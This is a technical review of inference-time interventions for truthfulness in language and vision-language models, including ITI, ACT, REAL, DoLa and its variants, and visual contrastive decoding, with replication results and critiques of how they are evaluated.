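Many later papers use ITI as a baseline, so there are now results for models that didn't exist in 2023. The closest to a replication is the test by Wang and colleagues, which used the original model and the same two amounts of training data. Trained on half of the benchmark, ITI raised the true*informative score by 6.8 points, compared with 11.8 in the original paper. With 40 training questions, the gain was 5.6 points instead of 13.

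The size of ITI's effect on written answers depends on which judge marks them, and a change of judge may explain much of this shrinkage. Wang and colleagues used a replacement based on a newer OpenAI model, davinci-002. The unmodified LLaMA-7B scored 23.1% with their set-up and 30.5% in the original paper. Neither score involved ITI, so the difference must come from the judge, prompt or code. The results agree closely on MC1, which tests the model's choice among fixed answers and needs no judge. ITI raised MC1 from 25.3% to 28.7% in Wang and colleagues' test and from 25.7% to 28.8% in Li and colleagues'.

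As in the original results, ITI offered little or no benefit when the prompt included worked examples. Wang and colleagues measured 39.5% without ITI and 39.4% with it.

Results on newer models are more mixed. The table lists them separately for each metric and judge, and includes two sources not discussed above. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) proposes another way to select heads. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, adjust the shift at each layer using feedback from the model's current activations.

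| Model | Protocol | Before | With ITI | Change | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | true*informative, 40 questions to learn from, original judge | 30.5 | 43.5 | +13.0 | Li and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | true*informative, two-fold, original judge | 30.5 | 42.3 | +11.8 | Li and colleagues |
| Alpaca | true*informative, original judge | 32.5 | 65.1 | +32.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Vicuna | true*informative, original judge | 51.5 | 74.0 | +22.5 | Li and colleagues |
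| LLaMA-7B | true*informative, 40 questions to learn from, davinci-002 judge | 23.0 | 28.6 | +5.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | true*informative, two-fold, davinci-002 judge | 23.1 | 29.9 | +6.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-2B | true*informative | 48.6 | 47.5 | −1.1 | Skifstad and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | truth only, GPT-5.1 judge | 56.4 | 57.6 | +1.2 | *The Truth Stays in the Family* |
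| Llama-2-7B-Chat | truth only, gpt-5-mini judge | 33.3 | 54.6 | +21.3 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | truth only, gpt-5-mini judge | 76.1 | 57.5 | −18.6 | Zhan and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | 25.5 | 27.4 | +2.0 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | MC1 | 26.9 | 32.9 | +6.0 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MC1 | 28.5 | 32.8 | +4.3 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | MC1 | 35.4 | 35.0 | −0.4 | Zhan and colleagues |
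| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MC1 | 38.6 | 36.7 | −1.9 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MC1 | 39.5 | 30.7 | −8.8 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MC1 | 40.2 | 24.5 | −15.7 | Zhan and colleagues |

ITI raised the MC1 scores of the three models that started below 30% but none of the four that started above 35%. The small falls for Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are within sampling error, since Zhan and colleagues list 409 test questions, which gives a score near 37% a margin of about 5 points either way. The Qwen models fell by much more than that. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped to 24.5%, which is close to random guessing, so ITI had removed most of its preference for true answers.

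Grouped-query attention, a more efficient design in newer models that makes several heads share part of their computation, can't be the whole explanation for the Qwen results, though Zhan and colleagues suspect it. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, tested ITI on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which both use grouped-query attention. Their own method raised MC1 by about 5 points on Gemma and almost 8 on Llama, about 1.5 and 3 points more than ITI, which implies that ITI gained roughly 3.5 and 5 points. A poor choice of heads or an excessive strength setting could explain the Qwen results just as well.

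The Gemma results also differ by metric. ITI improved MC1 but slightly lowered true*informative in the test by Skifstad and colleagues.

The two LLM-judged tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave very different results. ITI raised the truth score by 21 points in Zhan and colleagues' test and by 1 point in the other, and the unmodified model's truth scores differed by 23 points. Zhan and colleagues' judge rated only 5% of the model's answers informative without ITI and 6% with it. They multiply the average truth and informativeness scores, which gives combined scores of 1.8% without ITI and 3.4% with it. Almost all of the 21-point gain came from answers that their judge rated uninformative.

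### How much weight a rival's baseline can bear

Most of these tests are weak evidence about whether ITI's gains replicate. Researchers presenting a new method have good reason to tune it carefully and little reason to tune ITI with the same care, so a poor ITI score may only reflect poor settings.

Zhan and colleagues' own data show how much this can matter. Their main comparison gives ITI an MC1 score of 32.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also varied the strength while keeping 48 heads:

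| Strength | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 with ITI | 30.5 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 32.1 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 21.9 |

At a strength of 10, ITI's gain over the unmodified model would have been 6.6 points instead of 4.3, but at 20 ITI does worse than the unmodified model. Choosing the best strength after seeing the scores slightly overstates ITI's gain, but the scores vary enough with strength to show that a setting suited to one model can badly hurt another.

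Some researchers with rival methods do tune the baseline. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each direction they tested, so their smaller gain on LLaMA-7B deserves more weight. When rivals test ITI, their positive results are also more credible than their negative ones, because they have no reason to exaggerate ITI's gains. The gains on the Llama-2 7B models and on Llama-3-8B are therefore fairly good evidence that ITI works beyond its original models, at least on multiple choice. ITI also held up in an independent retest that compared likelihoods. A 2026 retest on an instruction-tuned Llama-3 model compared it with other methods under common conditions.

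### Adaptive steering

ITI applies the same shift whether or not the model was about to answer correctly. *Steering When Necessary* argues that this can spoil correct answers. Zhan and colleagues describe a similar failure. Without ITI, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to name the villain in the film *Gremlins*, but with ITI it gave a wrong name.

ACT changes ITI in two ways. Wang and colleagues keep a probe running on each selected head during generation and reduce the shift when the probe rates the activation as truthful. They also replace the single direction with several, reasoning that a logical fallacy and a confusion between two people may need different corrections. For each training question, they compute the difference between its true and false answers, then cluster these differences and learn a direction for each cluster.

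An ablation on LLaMA-7B separates the two changes:

| Version | True*informative |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 23.1 |
| One direction, fixed strength (ITI with the probe direction) | 27.6 |
| One direction, adaptive strength | 29.7 |
| Several directions, fixed strength | 40.4 |
| Several directions, adaptive strength (ACT) | 42.3 |

The adaptive strength that gives the method its name adds only about 2 points. Nearly all of ACT's advantage comes from using several directions.

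The 142% improvement for LLaMA in the paper's abstract is the relative rise in truth alone, from 24.0% to 58.0%. The relative rise in true*informative is 83%. The share of true answers that were informative fell from 96% to 73%, a bigger drop than Vicuna's under ITI. Llama-2-7B-Chat did better, with true*informative rising 17 points, from 48.6% to 65.5%, and truth rising 11.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also had ten people mark the answers, so the judge model's scores on steered text can be compared with human ones. On the unmodified LLaMA-7B, people marked 23.4% of answers true and the judge marked 24.0%. With ACT, people marked 47.9% true and the judge 58.0%, so the gain was 24.5 points by human marking and 34 by the judge's. This fits the worry that judges become less accurate once an intervention has changed a model's style. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, however, the gain was slightly larger by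 human marking than by the judge's (14 points against 11.5).

Wang and colleagues report that larger LLaMA models answer "I have no comment" more often, and that steering doesn't scale well beyond 7 billion parameters unless the prompt contains worked examples. Even with examples, ACT raised truth on the largest model, LLaMA-65B, by 14.2 points, from 58.1% to 72.3%, but raised true*informative by only 1.6, from 48.8% to 50.4%.

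### Joint training and better head selection

ITI computes each head's shift from an unmodified model. But shifting a head in an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, so they differ from the inputs used to compute those layers' shifts. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein et al., 2025) addresses this with LinEAS, a method that rescales and shifts individual activations. LinEAS trains the changes for all layers together to account for their effects on one another.

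The direct comparison between LinEAS and ITI is on toxic language. With 32 example sentences of each kind, toxic continuations from Gemma-2-2B fell from 4.0% to 0.7% with LinEAS and to 1.2% with ITI. With 1,024 examples, ITI did better on Gemma (0.3% against 0.95%), although LinEAS kept its lead on two Qwen models. LinEAS's joint training seems most useful when examples are scarce. For truthfulness, LinEAS was compared with the linear version of Activation Transport, the earlier method that beat ITI on Gemma and Llama. Activation Transport made the largest gain, but only with 1,024 examples. These results offer little evidence that LinEAS is a large advance over ITI on truthfulness.

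REAL keeps ITI's difference-of-means directions but chooses the heads differently. For each head, Zhan and colleagues train a small network that compresses the activations into a short sequence of codes, then measure how well those codes separate true answers from false ones. This can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. They shift the 48 best heads, as in ITI, but shift the more informative ones further. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the heads they chose hardly overlap with ITI's.

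REAL raised MC1 on all seven models, including those where ITI failed:

| Model | Unmodified | ITI | REAL | REAL's gain over unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 | +8.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 | +12.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 | +8.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 | +6.1 |
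| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 | +4.2 |

The abstract reports improvements over ITI of up to 81.5%, but that figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI had lowered the model's performance almost to chance. Compared with the unmodified model, the improvement is 4.2 points, or about 10%. The gains are smallest on the instruction-tuned models that started highest. Better head selection seems to make the shift much safer on newer models, but it hasn't produced gains as large as Alpaca's.

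## Contrasting a model's early and late layers

ITI learns its shift from answers that people have labelled true or false. DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") needs no such training, because it takes its weaker distribution from an earlier layer of the same model. Chuang and colleagues reasoned that a transformer's lower layers mostly handle grammar and familiar phrasing, and its upper layers add facts. If so, a token whose probability rises steeply between a lower layer and the last one is more likely to be right than one that was probable all along.

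### How DoLa chooses a token

A model normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer, but a researcher can apply it to the residual stream after any layer to see which tokens that layer favours. This technique is the logit lens. DoLa uses it at every step of generation:

1. It computes next-token probabilities q_j for several candidate layers j, and q_N for the last layer.
2. It picks the candidate layer, M, whose probabilities differ most from q_N.
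3. It applies the plausibility constraint to the last layer's probabilities, with the usual fraction of 0.1.
4. It scores each remaining token x by the log ratio F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x).
5. A softmax turns these scores back into probabilities, and the decoding rule picks a token.

The measure of difference in step 2 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If A is the average of the two distributions, then:

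JSD = ½ sum of q_N log(q_N/A) + ½ sum of q_j log(q_j/A)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington state, which is Olympia, though the larger city of Seattle is a tempting answer. The invented numbers below are for a model with 32 layers and a three-token vocabulary.

| Next token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 (last) | Score against layer 16 | DoLa's probability |
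|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.87 |
| a | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.10 | −1.50 | 0.02 |

The JSD from the last layer is 0.138 for layer 16 and 0.009 for layer 24, so DoLa contrasts the last layer with layer 16. All three tokens pass the cut-off of 0.05. Greedy decoding would have produced "Seattle", but "Olympia" is eight times as probable at the last layer as at layer 16, so DoLa gives it the highest score by a wide margin.

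The candidate layers are every second layer within a range, which the tester chooses using validation data. For LLaMA-7B, the upper half of the layers worked best on TruthfulQA and the lower half on the other tasks. DoLa tended to produce repetitive text, so when the model writes text, Chuang and colleagues also add a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

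### The original evidence

The case for DoLa began with an observation about LLaMA-7B. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the top layers, while its predictions for words like "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers. A larger check on news text found a similar pattern, with the bottom layer's predictions differing most from the last layer's for 76% of ordinary tokens but only 36% of tokens in names.

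In written answers to TruthfulQA, DoLa raised true*informative by 12 to 17 points across four sizes of LLaMA:

| Model | True*informative | Truth | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The largest gain, on LLaMA-33B, came with a 6-point drop in the truth score. The model refused less often, and many of its new answers were true, but it also made more false statements.

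The repetition penalty may explain part of the fall in refusals. The prompt tells the model it can reply "I have no comment", and common implementations of the penalty penalize tokens that appeared in the prompt as well as those already in the answer, which would make that reply less likely. Chuang and colleagues tested the penalty separately on two reasoning benchmarks but not on TruthfulQA, so it is unclear how much of the gain there comes from contrasting layers.

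They also used FACTOR, a benchmark that tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct continuation of a news or Wikipedia passage than to three false ones. DoLa's gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points. Contrasting with a randomly chosen layer usually lowered scores (LLaMA-13B fell from 61.1% to 53.8% on news), so the choice of layer matters, at least on FACTOR.

### The missing softmax

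In the most striking published result, LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice score (MC2) rose from 40.6% to 63.8%. About half of that gain depends on leaving out step 5.

Ordinary multiple-choice scoring adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which are never above zero, so an extra token can only lower the total. DoLa's raw score F is positive for any token that has become more probable since the earlier layer. If a tester adds up these scores instead, extra tokens can raise the total, which gives long answers an advantage.

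For example, suppose a false answer has 4 tokens with raw scores of 2 each, and a true answer has 8 tokens with raw scores of 1.5 each. The totals are 8 and 12, so the true answer scores higher only because it is longer. The softmax turns raw scores into log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from every token's score at a given position. If that amount is 3 at every position, the totals become 4 × (2 − 3) = −4 and 8 × (1.5 − 3) = −12, and the false answer scores higher.

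Chuang and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that they omitted the softmax only for TruthfulQA multiple choice, because the scores were higher without it. Da Silva and colleagues identified the length bias and showed how much it can affect scores without any contrast between layers. They shifted the last layer's logits until all were positive, added 20 to each and scored the answers without a softmax.

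| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa without softmax, as published | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| DoLa with softmax, Chuang and colleagues | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa with softmax, Da Silva and colleagues | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| Constant added, no contrast | 31.8 | 61.5 | 30.0 |

Adding a constant gives the model no new information about the world, yet it nearly matched the published result. It also raised MC2 on all ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested, and on MC1 it beat DoLa without the softmax every time. (They chose 20 because it gave the largest improvement, so they had tuned this control too.)

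With the softmax, LLaMA-7B still gains about 6 points on MC1 and 12 on MC2, and the two papers report nearly the same gains. But even in the original results, only LLaMA-7B had a sizable MC1 gain. At the three larger sizes, MC1 changed by about 1 point or less, while MC2 rose by 13 to 22 points without the softmax.

### Ten models, scored with the softmax

Da Silva and colleagues applied the softmax throughout and tested DoLa on models from seven families. They tried four ranges of candidate layers on each model: the bottom half, the middle half, the top half and all layers for the seven smaller models, and the four quarters for the three largest. They then used the best range for each model to test six cut-off fractions for the plausibility constraint, from 0, which turns it off, to 0.9.

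| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 19 → 28 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 18 → 23 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 21 → 21 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 19 → 19 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 28 → 28 | 85 → 86 |
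| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 27 → 27 | 83 → 82 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 30 → 30 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 33 → 30 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B gained more than a point on both benchmarks. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA but lost 3 points on FACTOR, and no other model improved by more than a point on either benchmark.

Da Silva and colleagues picked each model's settings by its score on the test itself, so the gains they report for DoLa on MC1 and FACTOR are upper bounds for the settings they tried. A finer search might have found better settings, but the scores varied little across ranges for most models.

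The MC2 and MC3 columns report scores at the setting that did best on MC1, rather than the best score for each metric. This matters most for Qwen 2 72B. A cut-off fraction of 0.5 beat 0.1 by 9 questions on MC1, so the table uses 0.5, but MC2 was 46% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.1. Most of the 17-point loss on MC2 therefore comes from selecting the setting on MC1. The 5-point loss on MC1 is more informative because it is the best result from the whole search.

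Some of the smaller changes are unreliable. An appendix table lists the unmodified Qwen 2 7B at 35.5% on MC1 instead of 39%, which would turn DoLa's loss on that model into a gain. But all three TruthfulQA scores for that baseline match one of the DoLa results from the layer search to four decimal places, so it is probably a copying error. The baselines for the two 70B Llama models also differ between tables by about 2 points.

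The two papers' results also conflict on the plausibility constraint. Da Silva and colleagues found that turning it off worked best for seven of the ten models, including LLaMA-7B, whose MC1 gain vanished at a fraction of 0.1. Chuang and colleagues report the gain at that same setting. The formula in Da Silva and colleagues' paper tests the earlier layer's probability, while the original tests the last layer's. This may be a misprint, but if their code does the same, it would have discarded far too many tokens whenever the constraint was on. The error wouldn't affect the models for which they turned the constraint off.

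### Whether facts emerge gradually

Da Silva and colleagues trace DoLa's failures to its premise that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. They used the logit lens to show that the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers both stayed low for many layers of each model, then rose sharply at the same layer. If a correct and an incorrect token are equally improbable at the earlier layer, subtracting that layer's log-probabilities changes both scores by the same amount and does not change which one ranks higher.

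In the extreme case, the earlier layer is completely flat and gives each of V tokens a probability of 1/V. The raw score is then:

F(x) = log q_N(x) + log V

The softmax removes the constant log V, so with the constraint off, DoLa returns exactly the model's own distribution. This fits several of the unchanged rows in the table, such as Llama 3 8B's MC2 score, which was 0.4884 with and without DoLa. Without the softmax, the constant stays and adds about 10.4 for every token in an answer, given LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000. Using a flat layer without the softmax is equivalent to Da Silva and colleagues' control. This may be why Chuang and colleagues reached 61.7% on MC2 by contrasting LLaMA-7B only with its word embeddings, before any layer had processed the question.

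Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the flatness directly in *PruneCD*. On 1,000 trivia questions, the early-layer distributions that DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 11.76 for a perfectly flat distribution over that vocabulary. The final layer's distributions averaged 1.37. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25.

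This is good evidence that DoLa's contrast is often empty. It is weaker evidence about how models store facts, because the logit lens reads every layer through a matrix trained for the last one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the output can be gibberish in early layers even when useful information is present in another form. A tuned lens, which trains a separate translation for each layer, often finds facts much earlier. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a 12-layer model's next-token accuracy rose fairly steadily under both methods, from 3% after the first layer to 39% after the last with the logit lens, and from 9% to 39% with the tuned lens. Those tokens came from general text, so the result doesn't establish when facts appear, but it is evidence against a universal sudden jump. DoLa relies on the logit lens, so it can fail when early layers are unreadable that way, even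 if knowledge does build up gradually.

The shared jump also doesn't explain which models benefit, since Da Silva and colleagues describe it in all ten, including LLaMA-7B and Pythia. They looked for differences in architecture that might separate the models and found none. They also suspected a second stage of pretraining on higher-quality text, but in OLMo the late jump was already present after 100 billion training tokens, early in the first stage.

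An empty contrast cannot explain the losses either. For Llama 2 70B and both Qwen models, the best range excluded the lowest layers, yet contrasting with the higher layers in that range cut MC1 by 7 to 11 points when the constraint was off. Those layers may already have favoured the correct answers, in which case subtracting their outputs would lower those answers' scores.

In some tasks, the upper layers can differ from one another in useful ways. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tracked the probability of a word that the prompt had forbidden across the layers of a 28-layer model. The probability stayed near zero until layer 21, and the cases where the model obeyed diverged from those where it didn't only in the last few layers. DoLa's JSD selection rule tends to avoid such late layers because they differ least from the final one. In DoLa's original tests on LLaMA-7B, always contrasting with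 layer 30 beat the JSD rule on all three multiple-choice scores, though this comparison omitted the softmax.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives less reason to expect that choosing layers better would fix the method. It tested 24 settings, including contrasts with the next-to-last layer, on Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, using 200 questions that the models got confidently wrong and 200 they got confidently right. Among settings that preserved at least 97% of the right answers, the best corrected only 2 to 4 more answers than it spoiled. Stronger contrasts did serious damage, including one that left Qwen-8B with 1% of its correct answers.

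### Newer models and later variants

The retest by Da Silva and colleagues covered only multiple-choice questions. When models write their own answers, DoLa still raises the true*informative score on most newer models. The table combines results from Yu and colleagues with results from *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows the change on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

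| Model | True*informative | Truth | Informativeness | GSM8K | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 → 40.8 | +4.8 | +20.6 | +0.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 Instruct | 37.9 → 51.8 | +7.8 | +13.3 | −2.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat) | 28.1 → 41.8 | +7.3 | +16.2 | −0.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GLM-4 9B (chat) | 56.1 → 48.4 | −5.0 | −5.5 | −3.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
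| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 37.3 → 52.6 | −9.8 | +24.4 | +1.0 | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 37.9 → 53.4 | −12.8 | +29.5 | +0.4 | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 37.6 → 51.2 | −16.1 | +38.0 | +0.5 | Yu and colleagues |

Wherever the combined score rose, informativeness rose more than truth, and on the three Llama 3 Instruct models truth fell sharply. DoLa mostly seems to make these models answer questions they would otherwise have declined, as it did with LLaMA-33B. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the task is to give the right fact, DoLa changed the exact-match accuracy of Yu and colleagues' three models by less than 0.4 points. Sun tested seven DoLa settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also found no gain in truthfulness.

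Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) most directly defend the original multiple-choice results in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. They report that DoLa raised Mistral-7B's MC2 score from 48.0% to 56.3%, where Da Silva and colleagues found no change, and that Gemma-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar gains. They followed the original protocol but don't specify whether they applied the softmax, so length bias could explain the gains.

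Their own variant picks the earlier layer by its attention pattern, for example by choosing the layer whose attention to the text differs most from the last layer's. On Mistral-7B, this rule chose from the upper half of the layers and DoLa's rule chose from the lower half, yet their MC2 scores were 56.4% and 56.3%. If the gain came from knowledge added between two particular layers, such different choices should have produced a larger difference in scores.

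Sakai and colleagues report a stronger result on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR, which Da Silva and colleagues didn't test. DoLa raised scores by 3 to 5 points on five newer models, including Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On the news part, scores for four of those five changed by less than a point. Another model, Gemma-2-2B, lost 12 points on Wikipedia and 21 on news. DoLa may therefore help some models with encyclopedic text, but a developer would have to test each model first.

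Other variants change what DoLa contrasts, or when:

- *PruneCD* replaces the early layer with a copy of the model that skips a few layers and then runs to the end. The tester finds the layers to skip by removing one at a time and seeing which removals hurt MC1 most. The pruned copy shares 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, so the contrast has some content.
- Zhang and colleagues train a small controller to decide, token by token, whether to contrast at all.
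- SLED, which *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes, uses the differences between layers to estimate which way the logits should move, then nudges them in that direction.
- *DeLTa* (2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits across the layers and extrapolates it. This depends even more heavily than DoLa on a gradual rise.

*PruneCD* reports the largest gain, raising true*informative on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 37.3% to 79.0%, but truth rose by only 4 points and informativeness by 43. The same model gained about half a point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues' controller improved all four of their models in the table, by 1 to 20 points on true*informative and 1 to 7 points on GSM8K. In the same tests, SLED changed true*informative by less than 1.5 points on three models and cut it by 14 on GLM-4. However, the controller needs annotated training data, which gives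 up part of DoLa's original appeal.

DoLa appears to be untested on reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies contrastive decoding to reasoning, but it does not contrast layers and intervenes only at tokens where the model is uncertain. The nearest available evidence is the GSM8K results, which range from a 1-point gain to a 3-point loss.

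## Contrastive decoding for models that read images

DoLa takes its weaker distribution from an earlier layer, which in many newer models offers little worth subtracting. With models that read images, developers can instead run the model a second time with a degraded view of the image and subtract those predictions from the originals. These methods target faithfulness to an image rather than truth about the world, but they use the same subtraction and plausibility constraint as contrastive decoding for text.

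### Counting objects that aren't there

A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors, called image tokens, and a language model reads them together with the user's text. Object hallucination means mentioning an object that the image doesn't contain, such as a fork in a photograph of a bare table.

One common measure, CHAIR, checks captions. It uses photographs from COCO, a public collection with labels for 80 kinds of object, and compares the objects in each caption with the labels. It gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

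CHAIR-I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. When they asked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, for a "short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. The figure rose to 62.7% when they asked for a "brief description", which produced longer captions.

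They therefore built POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each set has 3,000 questions, six for each of 500 images, and the right answer is "yes" for exactly half of them. The other half ask about objects that aren't in the image. Random sets choose these objects at random, popular sets use common objects, and adversarial sets use objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Later papers usually use all three kinds of set on each of three image collections, COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA.

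The even split makes it easy to see if a model leans towards one answer. The early version of LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions and got barely half of them right. POPE's main score, F1, penalizes this bias only lightly because it doesn't count correct "no" answers. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial sets and still scored an F1 of 66.7 with an accuracy of 50%, so accuracy is the safer figure to compare.

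### Three ways to impair the second run

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, reasoned that a model with an unclear picture falls back on what it learned from text and on which objects usually appear together. In their example, the image shows a black banana. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less likely and the model favours "yellow" and "green". Subtracting the noisy run should remove this habit and leave the evidence from the picture:

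score = (1 + α) × logit with the clean image − α × logit with the noisy image

With the usual α of 1, this is the clean logit plus the difference between the two runs' logits. The plausibility constraint uses the clean run's probabilities, usually with a fraction of 0.1.

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading role to the prompt, such as "You are a confused object detector", and leaves the image unchanged. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* that such prefixes made hallucinations more frequent.

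Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves both inputs unchanged but discards most of the image tokens after the early layers, keeping a small share that received little attention. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) argues that these few tokens lead the model to make plausible, scene-related errors, which are worth subtracting, whereas removing the whole image produces arbitrary ones.

In the first results, Leng and colleagues reported gains on POPE of up to 5.8 points in accuracy and 7.4 in F1. On COCO-Random, the InstructBLIP model scored 80.7% unmodified, 84.5% with VCD and 86.4% with ICD. The unmodified model in these comparisons sampled its answers. Leng and colleagues state this, and the InstructBLIP baseline in Wang and colleagues' paper matches theirs to two decimal places.

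### A push towards "yes"

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) retested VCD and SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and recorded how often the model answered "yes". The last two columns below can be calculated from the paper's figures because each set has 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones.

| Question set | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Correct "yes" (about) | False "yes" (about) |
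|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 1,140 | 30 |
| COCO-Random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 1,280 | 120 |
| COCO-Random | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 1,200 | 70 |
| GQA-Adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 1,270 | 350 |
| GQA-Adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 1,370 | 530 |
| GQA-Adversarial | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% | 1,320 | 420 |

On COCO-Random, the model had answered "no" too often and missed many objects, so VCD raised its accuracy by making it answer "yes" more often. On GQA-Adversarial, the model already answered "yes" too often, and the same change lowered its accuracy. VCD increased the number of false "yes" answers, the hallucinations that POPE tests for, on both sets. On COCO-Random, the number roughly quadrupled even though accuracy improved.

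The same pattern appears in the original VCD paper's supplement. With greedy decoding on COCO-Random, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.5%, but the share of "yes" answers that were correct fell from 97.3% to 91.8%.

Contrastive decoding favours "yes" answers because it subtracts an impaired run that leans towards "no". The noise mostly stopped the model from detecting real objects, instead of making it hallucinate objects as intended. On COCO-Random, the share of "yes" answers fell from 39.2% to 28.2% with the noisy image, and to 23.6% with SID's reduced set of image tokens.

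For example, suppose the logit for "yes" is 0.5 below the logit for "no" with the clean image, which makes "yes" 38% likely, and 2 below with the noisy image. Contrastive decoding adds the difference between the two runs, +1.5, to the clean margin of −0.5, for a final margin of +1. "Yes" is now 73% likely, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes" whether or not the object is in the picture.

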